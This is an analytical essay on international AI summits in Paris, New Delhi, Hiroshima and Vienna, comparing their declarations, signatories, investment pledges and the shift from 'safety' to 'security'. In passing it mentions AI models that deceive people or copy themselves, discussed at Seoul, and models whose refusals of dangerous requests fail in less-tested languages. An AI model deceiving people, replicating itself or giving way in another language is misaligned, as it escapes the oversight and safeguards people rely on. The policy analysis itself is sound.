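The amounts may overlap, so adding them together could count some money twice. Macron called the French total France's equivalent of Stargate, an American project to invest up to $500 billion in AI infrastructure, according to Silicon UK's *Macron Shares Deepfakes As AI Summit Begins*, which also reported the Emirati money. The total was more than forty times the roughly €2.5 billion France had spent on its national AI strategy since 2018, but it consisted of private plans for the coming years, which companies could change.

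Macron emphasised France's electricity supply in his pitch to investors. Nuclear power supplied more than three-quarters of the country's electricity, he said, and France had exported about 90 terawatt-hours the year before. Officials had found 35 sites for data centres. Macron answered President Trump's slogan, "drill, baby, drill", with "plug, baby, plug". He also urged European companies to buy European AI, and told the audience that choosing France and Europe for AI was "exactly what this summit is about".

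The remark was partly a sales pitch, since he was speaking to investors that evening and promised to discuss regulation with other leaders the next day. The French technology newsletter cafetech nevertheless judged, in *Des milliards pour l'IA... et rien d'autre*, that the summit mostly resembled a vast operation to promote France. When a host counts investment as its main success, warnings about the technology can put that success at risk.

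### Vance's competing frame

JD Vance, the American vice president, began his speech to the leaders on 11 February by saying that he had come to discuss "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago" (*JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*; Vance, 2025). At least one government had therefore understood the Bletchley title as a statement of priorities. Vance would have been rejecting the host's subject if Paris had been a second Safety Summit, but the host had already changed the subject.

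US Vice President JD Vance argued that American AI should remain the world's standard, that excessive regulation could kill the industry, that AI must be free of ideological bias and censorship, and that the technology should create jobs for American workers. He framed the problem as lost opportunity, blamed overcautious government, and proposed lighter regulation, power stations and chip factories as the remedy. He said "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future, but added near the end of his speech that safety concerns did not all "go out the window".

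He mainly criticized European law. He attacked the Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle illegal and harmful content, for policing "so-called misinformation". He said the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, imposed endless costs on small firms. Neither law is mainly about advanced AI, so his complaint was about European regulation of American technology companies in general.

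Vance also suspected the motives of large companies that ask for safety rules, because such rules can keep smaller rivals out. Amba Kak had raised a related worry at Bletchley. But Vance gave no example of a safety rule that a large company had obtained for this purpose. A rule may be necessary even if a company wants it for selfish reasons. The firms with the most chips and data may also do very well without rules.

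Vance portrayed China as a threat without naming it. He warned that working with authoritarian regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", and promised to block adversaries from gaining dangerous AI capabilities. Zhang Guoqing, a Chinese vice premier, was in the audience, according to London Business School's *Deconstructing JD Vance's speech on AI*. Vance wanted fewer restrictions on AI at home but stronger ones on who could acquire American technology abroad.

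He supported this view by comparing AI with the steam engine and with Bessemer steel, made by a nineteenth-century process that lowered the price of steel. Like Macron's reference to 1900, the comparison recalls industrial growth but leaves out industrial accidents. The US Congress passed safety laws for steamboat boilers in 1838 and 1852, after deadly explosions, and the steam industry kept growing.

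Vance ended his speech by describing a sabre he had held the day before at Les Invalides, the military museum in Paris. It had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. Vance said such weapons are "dangerous in the wrong hands" but are tools for liberty and prosperity in the right ones. The story flattered his French hosts and suggested that if AI is like a sword, the danger depends on who holds it, and the remedy is to make sure that friendly countries have the best AI. The comparison leaves out the risk of losing control of AI, because a sword cannot act on its own.

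The evening before Vance's speech, Macron promised to simplify European rules and "synchronize with the rest of the world." This weakens the R Street Institute's argument in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* that the speech deserves praise for changing the international discussion. As CSIS notes, the two men agreed on playing down risks and rights in favour of opportunity and investment. They disagreed about whose companies should benefit. Vance left without hearing the next speaker, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, although her speech was also optimistic about AI.

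### How the statement treats safety

The summit's declaration, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Digital Watch, 2025), has six priorities: wider access, trustworthy AI, innovation without market concentration, the future of work, sustainability and international cooperation. A note in the declaration limits it to civil uses of AI, as at earlier summits.

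Governments dealt with safety mainly in one short paragraph. They said the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there. They promised to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" and to continue work on transparency.

Governments used their firmest language about frontier risks at Bletchley, but in Paris they praised past work on safety and made promises only about false information and transparency. The word "risks" appears just once in the Paris statement, in the promise about information. The statement does not mention biological weapons, loss of control or the new International AI Safety Report. It also does not contain the risk thresholds that ministers in Seoul had hoped to propose by then.

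The speeches in Paris cannot explain this wording, because EU delegations had the text, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), by 7 February, three days before the opening. American pressure during the drafting is a more plausible influence. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in *The Times* that the United States had demanded a text without references to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The final version omits existential risk but refers to the environment and the UN, so if the report is right, France accepted only the first of these demands. France may also have had its own reasons for omitting existential risk, which was hardly a French priority.

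The Canadian Prime Minister's copy of the statement lists 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission. Climate Action later counted 61 countries. China and India signed, along with many governments that had not been at Bletchley, such as Senegal, Cambodia and Uruguay. The Canadian list includes 22 of the 28 Bletchley countries. The missing six are Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United States and the United Kingdom, although absence from the list does not prove that a government refused to sign.

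### Why the United States and Britain refused

The two best-known refusals had little in common. The United States declined to explain its refusal, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS reports that American officials disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. This explanation fits Vance's speech and the demands that *The Times* reported, but it is still an inference.

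Britain gave a vague reason for not signing the statement. A spokesperson said that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security" (BBC, *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Downing Street added that it did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security" (LBC, *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*, 2025). Five months later, the minister Twycross (2025) gave a member of the House of Lords almost the same explanation and noted that Britain had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

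Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was hard to identify anything in the statement that the British government disagreed with. Britain's complaint was about what the statement left out. The Bletchley and Seoul texts had also covered only civil uses of AI, but unlike the Paris text, they described how terrorists or criminals might misuse it. Still, Britain had signed vague declarations before, including its own. A wish to stay close to Washington might explain why it did not sign this one, but the timing alone is not enough to show this.

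Within days of the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". Britain moved away from the word "safety" at the same time as France, but kept more of the Bletchley agenda than France did.

### A lost chance or an overdue correction?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". His statement said that very powerful AI could bring the largest change to the labour market in human history, and that governments should measure its economic effects and eventually make sure that everyone shares the benefits. He was asking governments to do more on one of France's own themes for the summit, as part of his argument for taking advanced AI seriously. Amodei sells this technology, which gives him a reason to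 exaggerate its power but also a reason to play down its dangers.

Ó hÉigeartaigh went further, writing that the organisers had "excised" risk. As evidence, he reported that researchers and companies hurriedly moved presentations on security threats and safety frameworks to hotels around Paris, and that the International AI Safety Report was discussed in a back room. He also wrote that discussion of current harms was muted. CSIS reports that none of the companies that had published safety frameworks presented them at the summit. France therefore gave the companies that signed the Seoul commitments a much smaller audience than they could have expected.

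"Excised" describes the main stage better than the official documents, which kept both the trust track and the paragraph on safety. Experts also discussed loss of control extensively at side events, where Yoshua Bengio, who led the report, often spoke. The summit therefore left experts free to talk about catastrophic risk but separated them from the leaders who could have acted on what they said.

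Others criticized the lack of agreement on rules, including Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, who wrote *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. The Future of Life Institute urged governments not to sign such a vague statement.

The French government argued that Bletchley had been too narrow. This argument served its own interests, but many of Bletchley's critics, including trade unions, had asked for similar changes. In Paris, employers' and workers' organisations helped prepare the track on work. AI's energy use, which governments had never discussed at a summit, became a main topic. The Élysée cited a forecast that the sector's energy demand in 2026 would be ten times that of 2023 and called this unsustainable. French officials also named excessive market concentration as a problem, which Britain could hardly have done at a meeting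 built around the leading developers.

These were real additions, though parts of the summit worked against them. In the same press kit, the Élysée warned about AI's high electricity use and offered France's spare electricity to data centres. Low-carbon power reduces a data centre's emissions but not its demand for electricity. Officials who worried about concentration also celebrated deals that only very large investors could afford.

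The correction was also incomplete. The words "bias" and "discrimination" do not appear in the statement, although officials had promised to discuss discrimination in the trust track. France could also have added work and energy without neglecting advanced AI, since a week with more than 100 events had room for all three. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued instead that a summit covering everything would produce weak results on every subject, and that governments should deal with extreme risks in smaller, specialised meetings.

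### What the "action" consisted of

CSIS found comparatively few concrete measures in the statement. Most set up bodies to study a problem or support projects, and none required a company or government to change what it was doing.

The public-interest platform was the most ambitious. It became Current AI, a partnership of governments, philanthropic organisations and technology companies. SCAI's *Brief of Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* lists its launch among the Élysée announcements. Governments wanted it to fund shared data, open tools, computing power and training, which matched the original meaning of "action" as the delivery of public goods. But the statement gives it no budget, deadline or target, so governments have no agreed way to judge its success. A useful test would be whether schools, hospitals and small firms now use tools they could not otherwise have had.

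The energy observatory had a clearer task and a starting date. Fatih Birol, the head of the International Energy Agency, announced that it would open on 10 April 2025, collect data on AI's electricity needs and track uses of AI in the energy sector. Its figures can help a government decide how many power stations to build or whether to limit new data centres, but the agency cannot make either decision. France, the International Telecommunication Union and the UN Environment Programme also launched a coalition for sustainable AI.

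Governments backed a network of observatories to study how AI affects jobs and training. The Élysée published a separate *Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work*. These measures may improve policy after some years of data, but they don't immediately protect workers whose employers replace them with software.

The investments were much larger and could change what gets built, although investors would decide that and may have planned some of the projects before the summit. CSIS reports that some European officials were so disappointed with the results that they considered asking for an end to the summit series. They preferred to work through the UN and other existing institutions.

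## New Delhi, 2026: development, scale and voluntary cooperation

Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, announced the fourth summit while in Paris for the third. His government named it the AI Impact Summit and gave it the motto "A Time for Impact". The *Background Note*, which the government's AI agency, IndiaAI, issued months before the meeting, explains the choice. It lists recent statements on AI from the G20, the UN and African governments, and criticizes the gap "between global aspirations and the reality on the ground". It calls for the summit to move on from "high-level political statements" to measurable results.

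The name "Impact" was therefore partly a criticism of earlier summits, and it also moved attention from the people who build AI to the people who use it. An unreleased model with dangerous abilities is an obvious subject for a Safety Summit, but an Impact Summit is a more natural place to discuss how farmers, nurses and teachers use the models they already have.

The word "impact" in the summit's title can include harms such as job losses. In the background note, officials wrote that disrupted employment, worsening bias and rising energy use all demanded "urgent attention". The declaration omitted job losses and bias, so the drafting narrowed the subject more than the title did.

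### Threads, wheels and one family

The organisers divided the programme into three "Sutras", named People, Planet and Progress, and seven "Chakras", each a working group on one subject. In Sanskrit, a sutra is a thread or guiding principle, and a chakra is a wheel or centre of energy. Over 100 countries took part in the working groups, according to the Press Information Bureau (2026), the Indian government's press office.

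Both words appear in the declaration, so American, Chinese and European officials endorsed a text with Indian headings. The vocabulary presents AI governance as something a developing country can define in its own terms. The themes are less distinctive. The Paris statement already had "People and the Planet" in its title, so India added only "Progress".

The declaration opens with a Sanskrit slogan that its drafters translated as "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". It presents AI governance as benefiting everyone, including people who will never build or regulate the technology, but it does not imply that they should have a say in that governance. A second slogan, "the world is one family", which India also used for its G20 presidency in 2023, appears in the passage on AI resources. It suggests that rich countries have a duty to share chips, data and models with poor ones, but governments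 promised no transfers, and in the preamble they affirmed respect for "national sovereignty".

The logo came from a public contest with 599 entries, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India-AI Impact Summit 2026 Logo Unites Ethics, Heritage, and Modern AI Vision* (2025). The winner, Ajith P. Suresh, placed the Ashoka Chakra, the wheel on India's flag, at the centre and surrounded it with flares representing a neural network. Officials said the wheel stood for ethical governance, justice and constitutional values. Suresh said the flares showed "India's vision extending to the world". An open contest fits the idea that AI governance belongs to ordinary people, but the design puts India at the centre and has everyone else receiving its vision.

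### An exhibition with 600,000 recorded visitors

The main site was Bharat Mandapam, a convention and exhibition complex whose name combines the Hindi word for India with a word for a pillared hall. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj et al., 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, counts 22 heads of state or government and more than 300 exhibitors in ten pavilions.

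Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) reports that S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry, said the government had opened the doors to democratise the summit and give more people access to leading thinkers on AI. A hall full of young engineers suggests that AI belongs to anyone who wants to use it or build a business on it, whereas the house at Bletchley suited a story about a few experts protecting the world. Visitors could look at products and listen to talks, but officials had finished the declaration before the exhibition opened.

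Singh and colleagues and Alanoca and Okolo put attendance at about 600,000, while Brookings gives 300,000. None of them explains how attendees were counted. The higher figure might include people who came on several days more than once, and the lower figure only once, though this is a guess. Either figure shows wide public interest in AI, but attendance doesn't measure how many people influenced policy.

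The government also publicised a Guinness World Record for the 250,946 people who took a "Responsible AI Pledge" within 24 hours, according to New India Samachar's *The world adopted the New Delhi AI Declaration* (2026). A mass pledge presents responsible AI as a matter of personal conduct, although the students who took it have no control over how a bank or a hospital uses AI on them.

### The Global South and the middle powers

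India was the first country in the Global South to host a summit in the series. Its officials framed the problem as exclusion, arguing that a few countries and companies were developing AI without accounting for the languages, data and needs of most of the world's people. They proposed spreading both the technology and the means of making it.

Other speakers talked about "middle powers". Leicht's *What AI Summits Are For* describes these as countries that do not develop frontier AI but have enough economic or institutional strength to matter beyond their borders. Their problem is that they depend on other countries for AI. The United States and China together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to Nolan's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, told the summit that every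 organisation running AI needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button". Alanoca and Okolo connect this theme to a speech at Davos earlier in 2026 by the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, who described a "rupture in the world order". They write that the Indian government championed the idea.

Exclusion and dependence call for different policies. A government that puts an American chatbot in every school reduces exclusion but increases dependence. France worries about depending on foreign suppliers even though it is not part of the Global South, while a small, poor country with little prospect of building its own models may want cheap access first.

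In *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute told NBC News that India was the country most confidently rejecting the idea that AI is a race between the United States and China. Yet during the summit India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance that aims to secure semiconductor supplies and counter Chinese AI efforts. India may have judged that it needs the chips, but joining makes it harder to maintain a position between the two powers.

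The AI Now Institute had pointed to this tension a month earlier, noting that Google Pay and Walmart-owned PhonePe dominate India's public payments system, which Indian officials present as an alternative to dependence on large technology companies. It also objected to treating the Global South as a single group with shared interests. India sells software platforms to other developing countries, so it stands to profit if they adopt the technology it promotes on their behalf.

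### Seven pillars, all voluntary

India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the final declaration, which has a short passage on each Chakra. The table lists the problems Indian officials described in their background note alongside what governments did about them.

| Pillar in the declaration | Problem in the background note | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI Resources | A few places hold the resources needed to develop AI | Took note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
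| Economic Growth and Social Good | Useful applications remain scattered and hard to expand | Took note of the Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of successful projects |
| Secure and Trusted AI | Poorer countries lack tools to test models, audit algorithms and detect bias | Recognised a Trusted AI Commons of tools, benchmarks and advice |
| Science | Researchers have unequal access to AI tools and partners | Took note of a network of scientific institutions |
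| Access for Social Empowerment | AI leaves out Indigenous languages and contains gender bias | Took note of a platform for exchanging knowledge |
| Human Capital | Workers face job losses, outdated skills and growing inequality | Took note of principles for reskilling and a workforce playbook |
| Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency | AI needs more energy than some countries can easily supply | Recognised guiding principles and took note of an infrastructure playbook |

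To "take note" of something in a diplomatic text is to acknowledge it without approving it. Governments also used the word "voluntary" in all seven passages. Every government that endorsed the declaration took note of the charter on AI resources, but only 25 countries and international organisations endorsed the charter itself, according to Singh and colleagues.

Governments defined several problems more narrowly in the declaration than officials had in the background note. Officials had written that AI resources were "concentrated among select nations and corporations". In the declaration, governments recognised the importance of affordable access, which a company can provide while keeping its market share. They also treated job displacement as a shortage of skills, which places the burden on workers to retrain. Officials had earlier wanted to ensure that people shared broadly in the gains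 from higher productivity.

The Global AI Impact Commons is the most practical of the new projects. Each entry describes an AI tool already in use, with its results, its partners, and the money and staff it needed. One entry covers Adalat AI, a tool used in Indian courts and now in pilots in Africa, where some countries share India's common-law tradition. Singh and colleagues support the Commons but recommend adding failed projects and cases of harm to users. Without these additions, a health ministry could learn that a diagnostic tool worked somewhere but not how often similar tools fail.

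Governments supported energy-efficient AI systems partly because cheaper AI would reach more people. In an essay in the Carnegie India collection, Adarsh Ranjan warns that Indian data centres could use 358 billion litres of water in 2030, up from an estimated 150 billion in 2025, and that India has no binding sustainability requirements for them. Total use could rise even with efficient models if companies build enough new data centres.

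### How "safe" became "secure"

The track on AI's dangers changed its name from "Safe and Trusted AI" to "Secure and Trusted AI" before the summit. The background note and IndiaAI's *About the Summit* page use the old name, while the declaration uses the new one. The draft that the Council of the European Union circulated on 10 February already has the new heading, so nothing said in New Delhi can explain the change. Later corrections to the draft's spelling and grammar did not alter its meaning.

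European officials had little time to negotiate. The Council of the European Union's *Commission’s intention to enter into discussions* (2026) dates from 15 January, less than four weeks before the revised draft. By 13 February the Council had sent delegations the text for endorsement. India published the declaration a day late, on 21 February, but the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, gave a reason unrelated to the wording. "We are just trying to maximise the number," he said of the signatories, according to The Daily Tribune's *AI summit statement delayed to ‘maximise’ signatories*.

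The working group's proposed "AI Safety Commons" became the Trusted AI Commons, and the track on "Inclusion for Social Empowerment" became "Access for Social Empowerment". Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* (2026) reports that in the week before the summit, the organiser Abhishek Singh was still promising a "global governance framework for AI" from the safety group, which Brazil and Japan co-chaired. The declaration mentions only a "voluntary guidance note", and it is unclear whether this is the same document renamed.

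It is also unclear who asked for these changes. The closest account is Tejas Bharadwaj's in the Carnegie India collection. He writes that India did not push to include safety in the declaration, but he does not name a government that objected to it. American pressure is plausible, given Vance's speech in Paris and Washington's objections to the statement issued there.

But the Indian organisers had their own reasons. Abhishek Singh told Transformer that "the conversations have moved on from Bletchley Park" and that "the worst has not come true", although he said frontier safety was still open for discussion. In the background note, officials had already favoured technical tools over rules that "may stifle innovation". India could have arrived at much of this language without US influence.

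Bharadwaj's argument that India broadened the earlier focus on safety to include security is hard to accept. Governments at Bletchley had already discussed cyberattacks and biological weapons, and ministers in Seoul had described models that deceive people or copy themselves. In New Delhi, governments named no particular danger and said only that understanding the "potential security aspects" of AI remained important. Security usually concerns deliberate attacks, while safety also covers accidents and loss of control, though the word "robust" in the same passage may cover some accidental failures.

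### Rejecting global governance and signing the declaration

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026). He argued that governance must be local, and that talk of safety could become an excuse for centralised and even tyrannical control. He called climate and equity "ideological, risk-focused obsessions".

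Kratsios welcomed the change in the summits' names from "safety" to "action" to "impact", but doubted that it was "much more than cosmetic" because other forums, such as the UN's dialogue on AI governance, still kept up "a general atmosphere of fear".

His own proposal had much in common with India's. Kratsios said that developing countries were falling behind because they lacked finance and technical skills, and that they should adopt AI quickly. But he defined "real AI sovereignty" as owning and using the best available technology, which he said was American. He announced new finance for countries that import American systems, a programme to include those countries' leading companies in the exports, and a corps of technical volunteers. Under this plan, a country could own its data centres and keep its data at home but still need American companies for new chips and models.

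The next day, the United States appeared among the signatories of the declaration. The declaration does not contain the word "governance", and every new project in it is voluntary, so Kratsios could endorse it without contradicting his speech. By contrast, on the day Kratsios spoke, the European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) presented the EU's endorsement as part of a commitment to "strengthening global AI governance".

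Brookings suggests that the American signature might show some openness to voluntary cooperation. It may equally show that signing required nothing of Washington. The text meets more of Washington's reported demands than the Paris statement did, because it leaves out the UN and existential risk and covers the environment only through AI's demands on energy and natural resources. American money, data or staff for the Trusted AI Commons would be better evidence of cooperation than the signature. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reports that Washington signed a separate AI declaration with India during the summit, which fits Kratsios's preference for bilateral deals.

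Britain's signature is harder to explain from the text. Britain cited global governance and national security as its reasons for refusing to sign in Paris, and the New Delhi declaration is no clearer on either. Britain made the same choice as the United States both times, but two decisions are weak evidence that it was following Washington.

### Why the number of signatories varies

The longest official list has 92 entries: 90 countries, the European Union and a UN agency, the International Fund for Agricultural Development. Published totals differ mainly because governments kept joining.

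The New Delhi Declaration had 88 endorsers on 21 February, comprising 86 countries and two organisations, according to the public broadcaster News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Some news outlets reported only the 86 countries. Three days later, IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, bringing the total to 91. The copy of the declaration from the Embassy of India in Belgrade has 89 names because it includes Bangladesh but not the other two. Colombia, which is on the foreign ministry's list, brings the total to 92. A table in the Carnegie India collection gives 92 countries plus the two organisations, which seems to count the organisations twice.

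The signatories include Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine, as well as all the G7 countries. Singh and colleagues see this as proof that a developing country can set terms that many countries will accept. A text that binds no one is also much easier for rivals to sign together.

### What the companies promised

Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and India's Sarvam AI, signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They promised to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, so that officials and researchers can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. They also promised to strengthen their testing in under-represented languages and cultures.

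Abhishek Singh had wanted usage data to help governments plan retraining. Anthropic was already publishing such data, so at least one signatory was largely promising to continue what it already did. Companies will also analyze the data themselves, so they will decide what outsiders can learn.

The promise on languages could help with safety as well as access, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in a language its developer has tested less. But neither commitment would make a company delay or abandon a model, as a clause in the Seoul commitments could. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan it was "a good sign" that there were any commitments, and hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said people in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "with greater urgency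 than ever", but that none of these topics had made it into the official outcome.

The organisers also had Modi pose on stage holding hands with technology executives. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) notes that most of the executives came from large American companies and that all were men. The joined hands suited the slogan about one family, but the chain included only a head of government and people who sell AI. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, said that anyone who saw only the photographs would think the summit was about "Silicon Valley's Impact in India", though he had also met many people there who wanted open-source AI adapted to their own cultures.

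### Did the summit share power or products?

Singh and colleagues credit the summit with making development and the spread of AI to poor communities "legitimate organizing principles" for international cooperation. The declaration is consistent with this view on access and development, which run through most of its pillars. But it does not mention languages, which officials had made central to the inclusion track. Languages appear only in the companies' promises, which leaves the developers that had neglected them responsible for fixing the problem.

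The programme strongly supports the common complaint that the summit was a trade fair. Brookings calls it "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". The exhibition ran from 16 to 20 February with dedicated areas for start-ups and investors, according to Wired-Gov's *What to Expect from the India AI Impact Summit 2026*, while the research symposium had one day. Abhishek Singh listed "projecting India as the service provider for AI" among the summit's main goals.

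The largest figures of the week were also for investment. Vaishnaw said he expected over $200 billion for AI and advanced technology within two years. Two Indian conglomerates, Reliance and Adani, pledged $210 billion between them, but Reliance's share covers seven years and Adani's runs to 2035, so a large part of that money falls outside the minister's two-year period. Still, the summit was more than a trade fair. It involved working groups from over 100 countries, and some of their projects could outlast the exhibition.

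Transformer argued before the summit that it covered too much to achieve anything concrete. Lucia Velasco, who co-wrote the paper on the future of the summit series, doubted that an AI superpower had any reason to discuss national security with countries far behind it. She favours a small group for advanced AI and a wider one for the public interest. None of the declaration's seven pillars has a target or a deadline, which supports Transformer's concern. Breadth is only part of the reason, because governments could still have set one modest target for each pillar, such as a number of languages for safety tests.

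A small group would also have drawbacks. Rachel Adams of the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa told Transformer that mainstream discussions of AI safety had not included enough expertise from the Global South. For this reason, she and her partners planned to launch an AI safety research network at the summit. Yoshua Bengio also presented the new International AI Safety Report in New Delhi, so people could discuss severe risks with a wider audience than at Bletchley, even though governments left those risks out of the declaration.

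There is evidence both for and against the claim that the summit included civil society. Officials received over 600 responses from citizens and consulted more than 500 organisations on the working groups' themes, according to AI Spectrum India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 to Focus on Democratizing AI*. Civil society groups also ran sessions in the main programme. Hickok and colleagues, whose own organisations gathered over 400 experts at one event, acknowledge this access but say it rarely led to influence. The organisers kept civil society out on 19 February, when Modi spoke and heads of state and executives attended.

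The drafting dates support Hickok and colleagues. The draft reached Brussels in its final form at least six days before groups spoke at the summit, so what groups said there could not have changed it. The earlier consultations could have, but their published totals do not show which proposals officials accepted. The declaration contains nothing on human rights and no way to track whether anyone uses the new platforms.

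Before the summit, the AI Now Institute predicted that "democratization" might come to mean access to AI products without any change in who controls chips, data and models. In the declaration, governments called for cheaper access to AI resources but said nothing about who should own them.

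## Hiroshima, Vienna and The Hague: cities associated with war and arms control

British ministers used Bletchley Park's wartime history in their speeches, but the declaration shows no sign of it. Hiroshima, Vienna and The Hague are better places to look for such an effect, because people already associate them with subjects directly relevant to dangerous technology: Hiroshima with the atomic bomb, Vienna with nuclear inspection and The Hague with the law of war. The meetings also allow two comparisons, because two very different groups produced texts under Hiroshima's name, and a forum that began in The Hague later moved to two other cities.

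### Two groups, one city

Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023 and hosted the leaders' summit in Hiroshima that May. The leaders started talks there on generative AI, which they named the Hiroshima AI Process. In a statement that October, the G7 (2023) welcomed the main results, a set of guiding principles and a code of conduct for companies.

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists 11 voluntary actions for companies, including testing models before and after release, publishing the models' limitations, sharing information about incidents, protecting models from theft and helping users recognise AI-generated content. The code does not mention the bombing of Hiroshima. Its only reference to nuclear weapons is in a standard list of dangers, alongside chemical and biological weapons.

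Companies should also consider the risk of "a chain reaction" whose effects could reach "up to an entire city". This line makes sense without Hiroshima, although it is easy to read as an allusion to the bomb in a document named after the city. It also covers harm to a community or a field of activity, and EU legislators later repeated it almost word for word in the preamble to the AI Act.

The code has fairly clear origins outside Hiroshima. The G7 built it on the OECD's existing AI principles. Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, a supportive statement from an American developer, also traces it to promises that companies had made at the White House in July 2023. The G7 influenced the code more visibly than the city did, since the code warns companies against undermining "democratic values", a natural concern for the G7.

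The G7 leaders used Hiroshima's history in May 2023 in a statement on nuclear disarmament, which was separate from their process on AI. They therefore did not need to mention the atomic bomb in the AI code of conduct.

Religious leaders emphasised Hiroshima much more in July 2024, when representatives of 11 religions met there to sign the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a statement of principles that the Vatican had launched four years earlier with Microsoft, IBM and others. The organisers explained their choice of city in the Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024), calling it "a powerful testament to the consequences of destructive technology". The signing took place in the Peace Memorial Park, near the point above which the bomb exploded.

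The signatories in Hiroshima signed the Rome Call, a text from 2020. Religions for Peace Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) reproduces the text, which sets out six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. It deals with discrimination, education and facial recognition, but does not mention weapons or otherwise suggest a connection to Hiroshima.

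The city's history appears in a second document, Religions for Peace Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace Hiroshima Appeal*, which the organisers presented on the last day. It begins with the single bomb that left the city in ruins and quotes the inscription on the victims' cenotaph. It then likens armies' current use of AI to 1945, when a leading-edge technology used for war caused a massive tragedy. The appeal warns of weapons that attack without human judgement and of leaving the decision to use nuclear weapons to AI. It calls for an immediate end to all armed conflicts, the abolition of nuclear weapons and a commitment not to use AI to harm or destroy life.

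Three of the G7's seven members have nuclear weapons and could hardly have endorsed abolishing them in a code for software companies. The religious leaders had no arsenals or alliances to protect, and nobody expected them to carry out what they asked for.

*In Hiroshima, the Vatican Joined Religious Leaders to Change the Narrative*, a Religion News Service report published by Word&Way, found the participants more interested in how AI might help to build peace than in an apocalypse. Meeting in Hiroshima did not commit them to a frame of catastrophe, because the city has symbolized both destruction and reconciliation since 1945 and speakers can choose which to emphasize.

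### Vienna's "Oppenheimer moment"

Vienna is the seat of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Austria also hosted a 2014 conference on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, which contributed to the 2017 treaty banning them.

On 29 and 30 April 2024, the Austrian government held a conference in Vienna's Hofburg palace on autonomous weapons, which, once switched on, select and attack targets without further human decision. *Vienna conference affirms commitment to new international law*, an account by the pro-treaty campaign Stop Killer Robots, puts attendance at 144 states and more than 1,000 participants. Austria's foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, told them: "This is the 'Oppenheimer moment' of our generation!" J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that designed the first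 atomic bombs and later argued for international control of atomic energy.

The official chair's summary, quoted in Dawn's *Vienna conference urges regulation of AI weapons*, also uses the phrase and warns of a scientific breakthrough heading "down a very dangerous path". This is a clearer case than Bletchley of symbolic language moving from a speech into a document, but it is limited evidence of the city's influence. Oppenheimer has no particular connection with Vienna, and a film about him had won the Academy Award for best picture seven weeks earlier, so the film is at least as likely a source for the phrase as the city. Austria also controlled the wording, because a chair's summary is the host's own account and does not need other governments' approval.

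The comparison with Oppenheimer conveyed urgency but contributed very little to the proposed remedy. The Arms Control Association's *Strong Support at Conference for 'Killer Robot' Regulation* reports Schallenberg's conclusion that governments should prohibit autonomous weapons that are unethical or cannot comply with international law, and regulate the rest. This approach draws more on the laws of war than on nuclear inspections. According to RUSI's *The Way Forward on Autonomous Weapons after the Vienna Conference*, the hosts and most panellists wanted binding rules, and Austria was ready to start negotiating without the reluctant states.

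Austria had a strong reason to hold the meeting in a forum of its own. Governments had discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN-backed treaty whose members decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. Article 36's *Vienna Conference* describes those talks as deadlocked. Austria kept making the same case inside the CCW, which is closer to campaigning than to forum shopping. The conference followed regional meetings in Costa Rica, Luxembourg, Trinidad and Tobago, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, so the demand for a treaty did not begin in Vienna.

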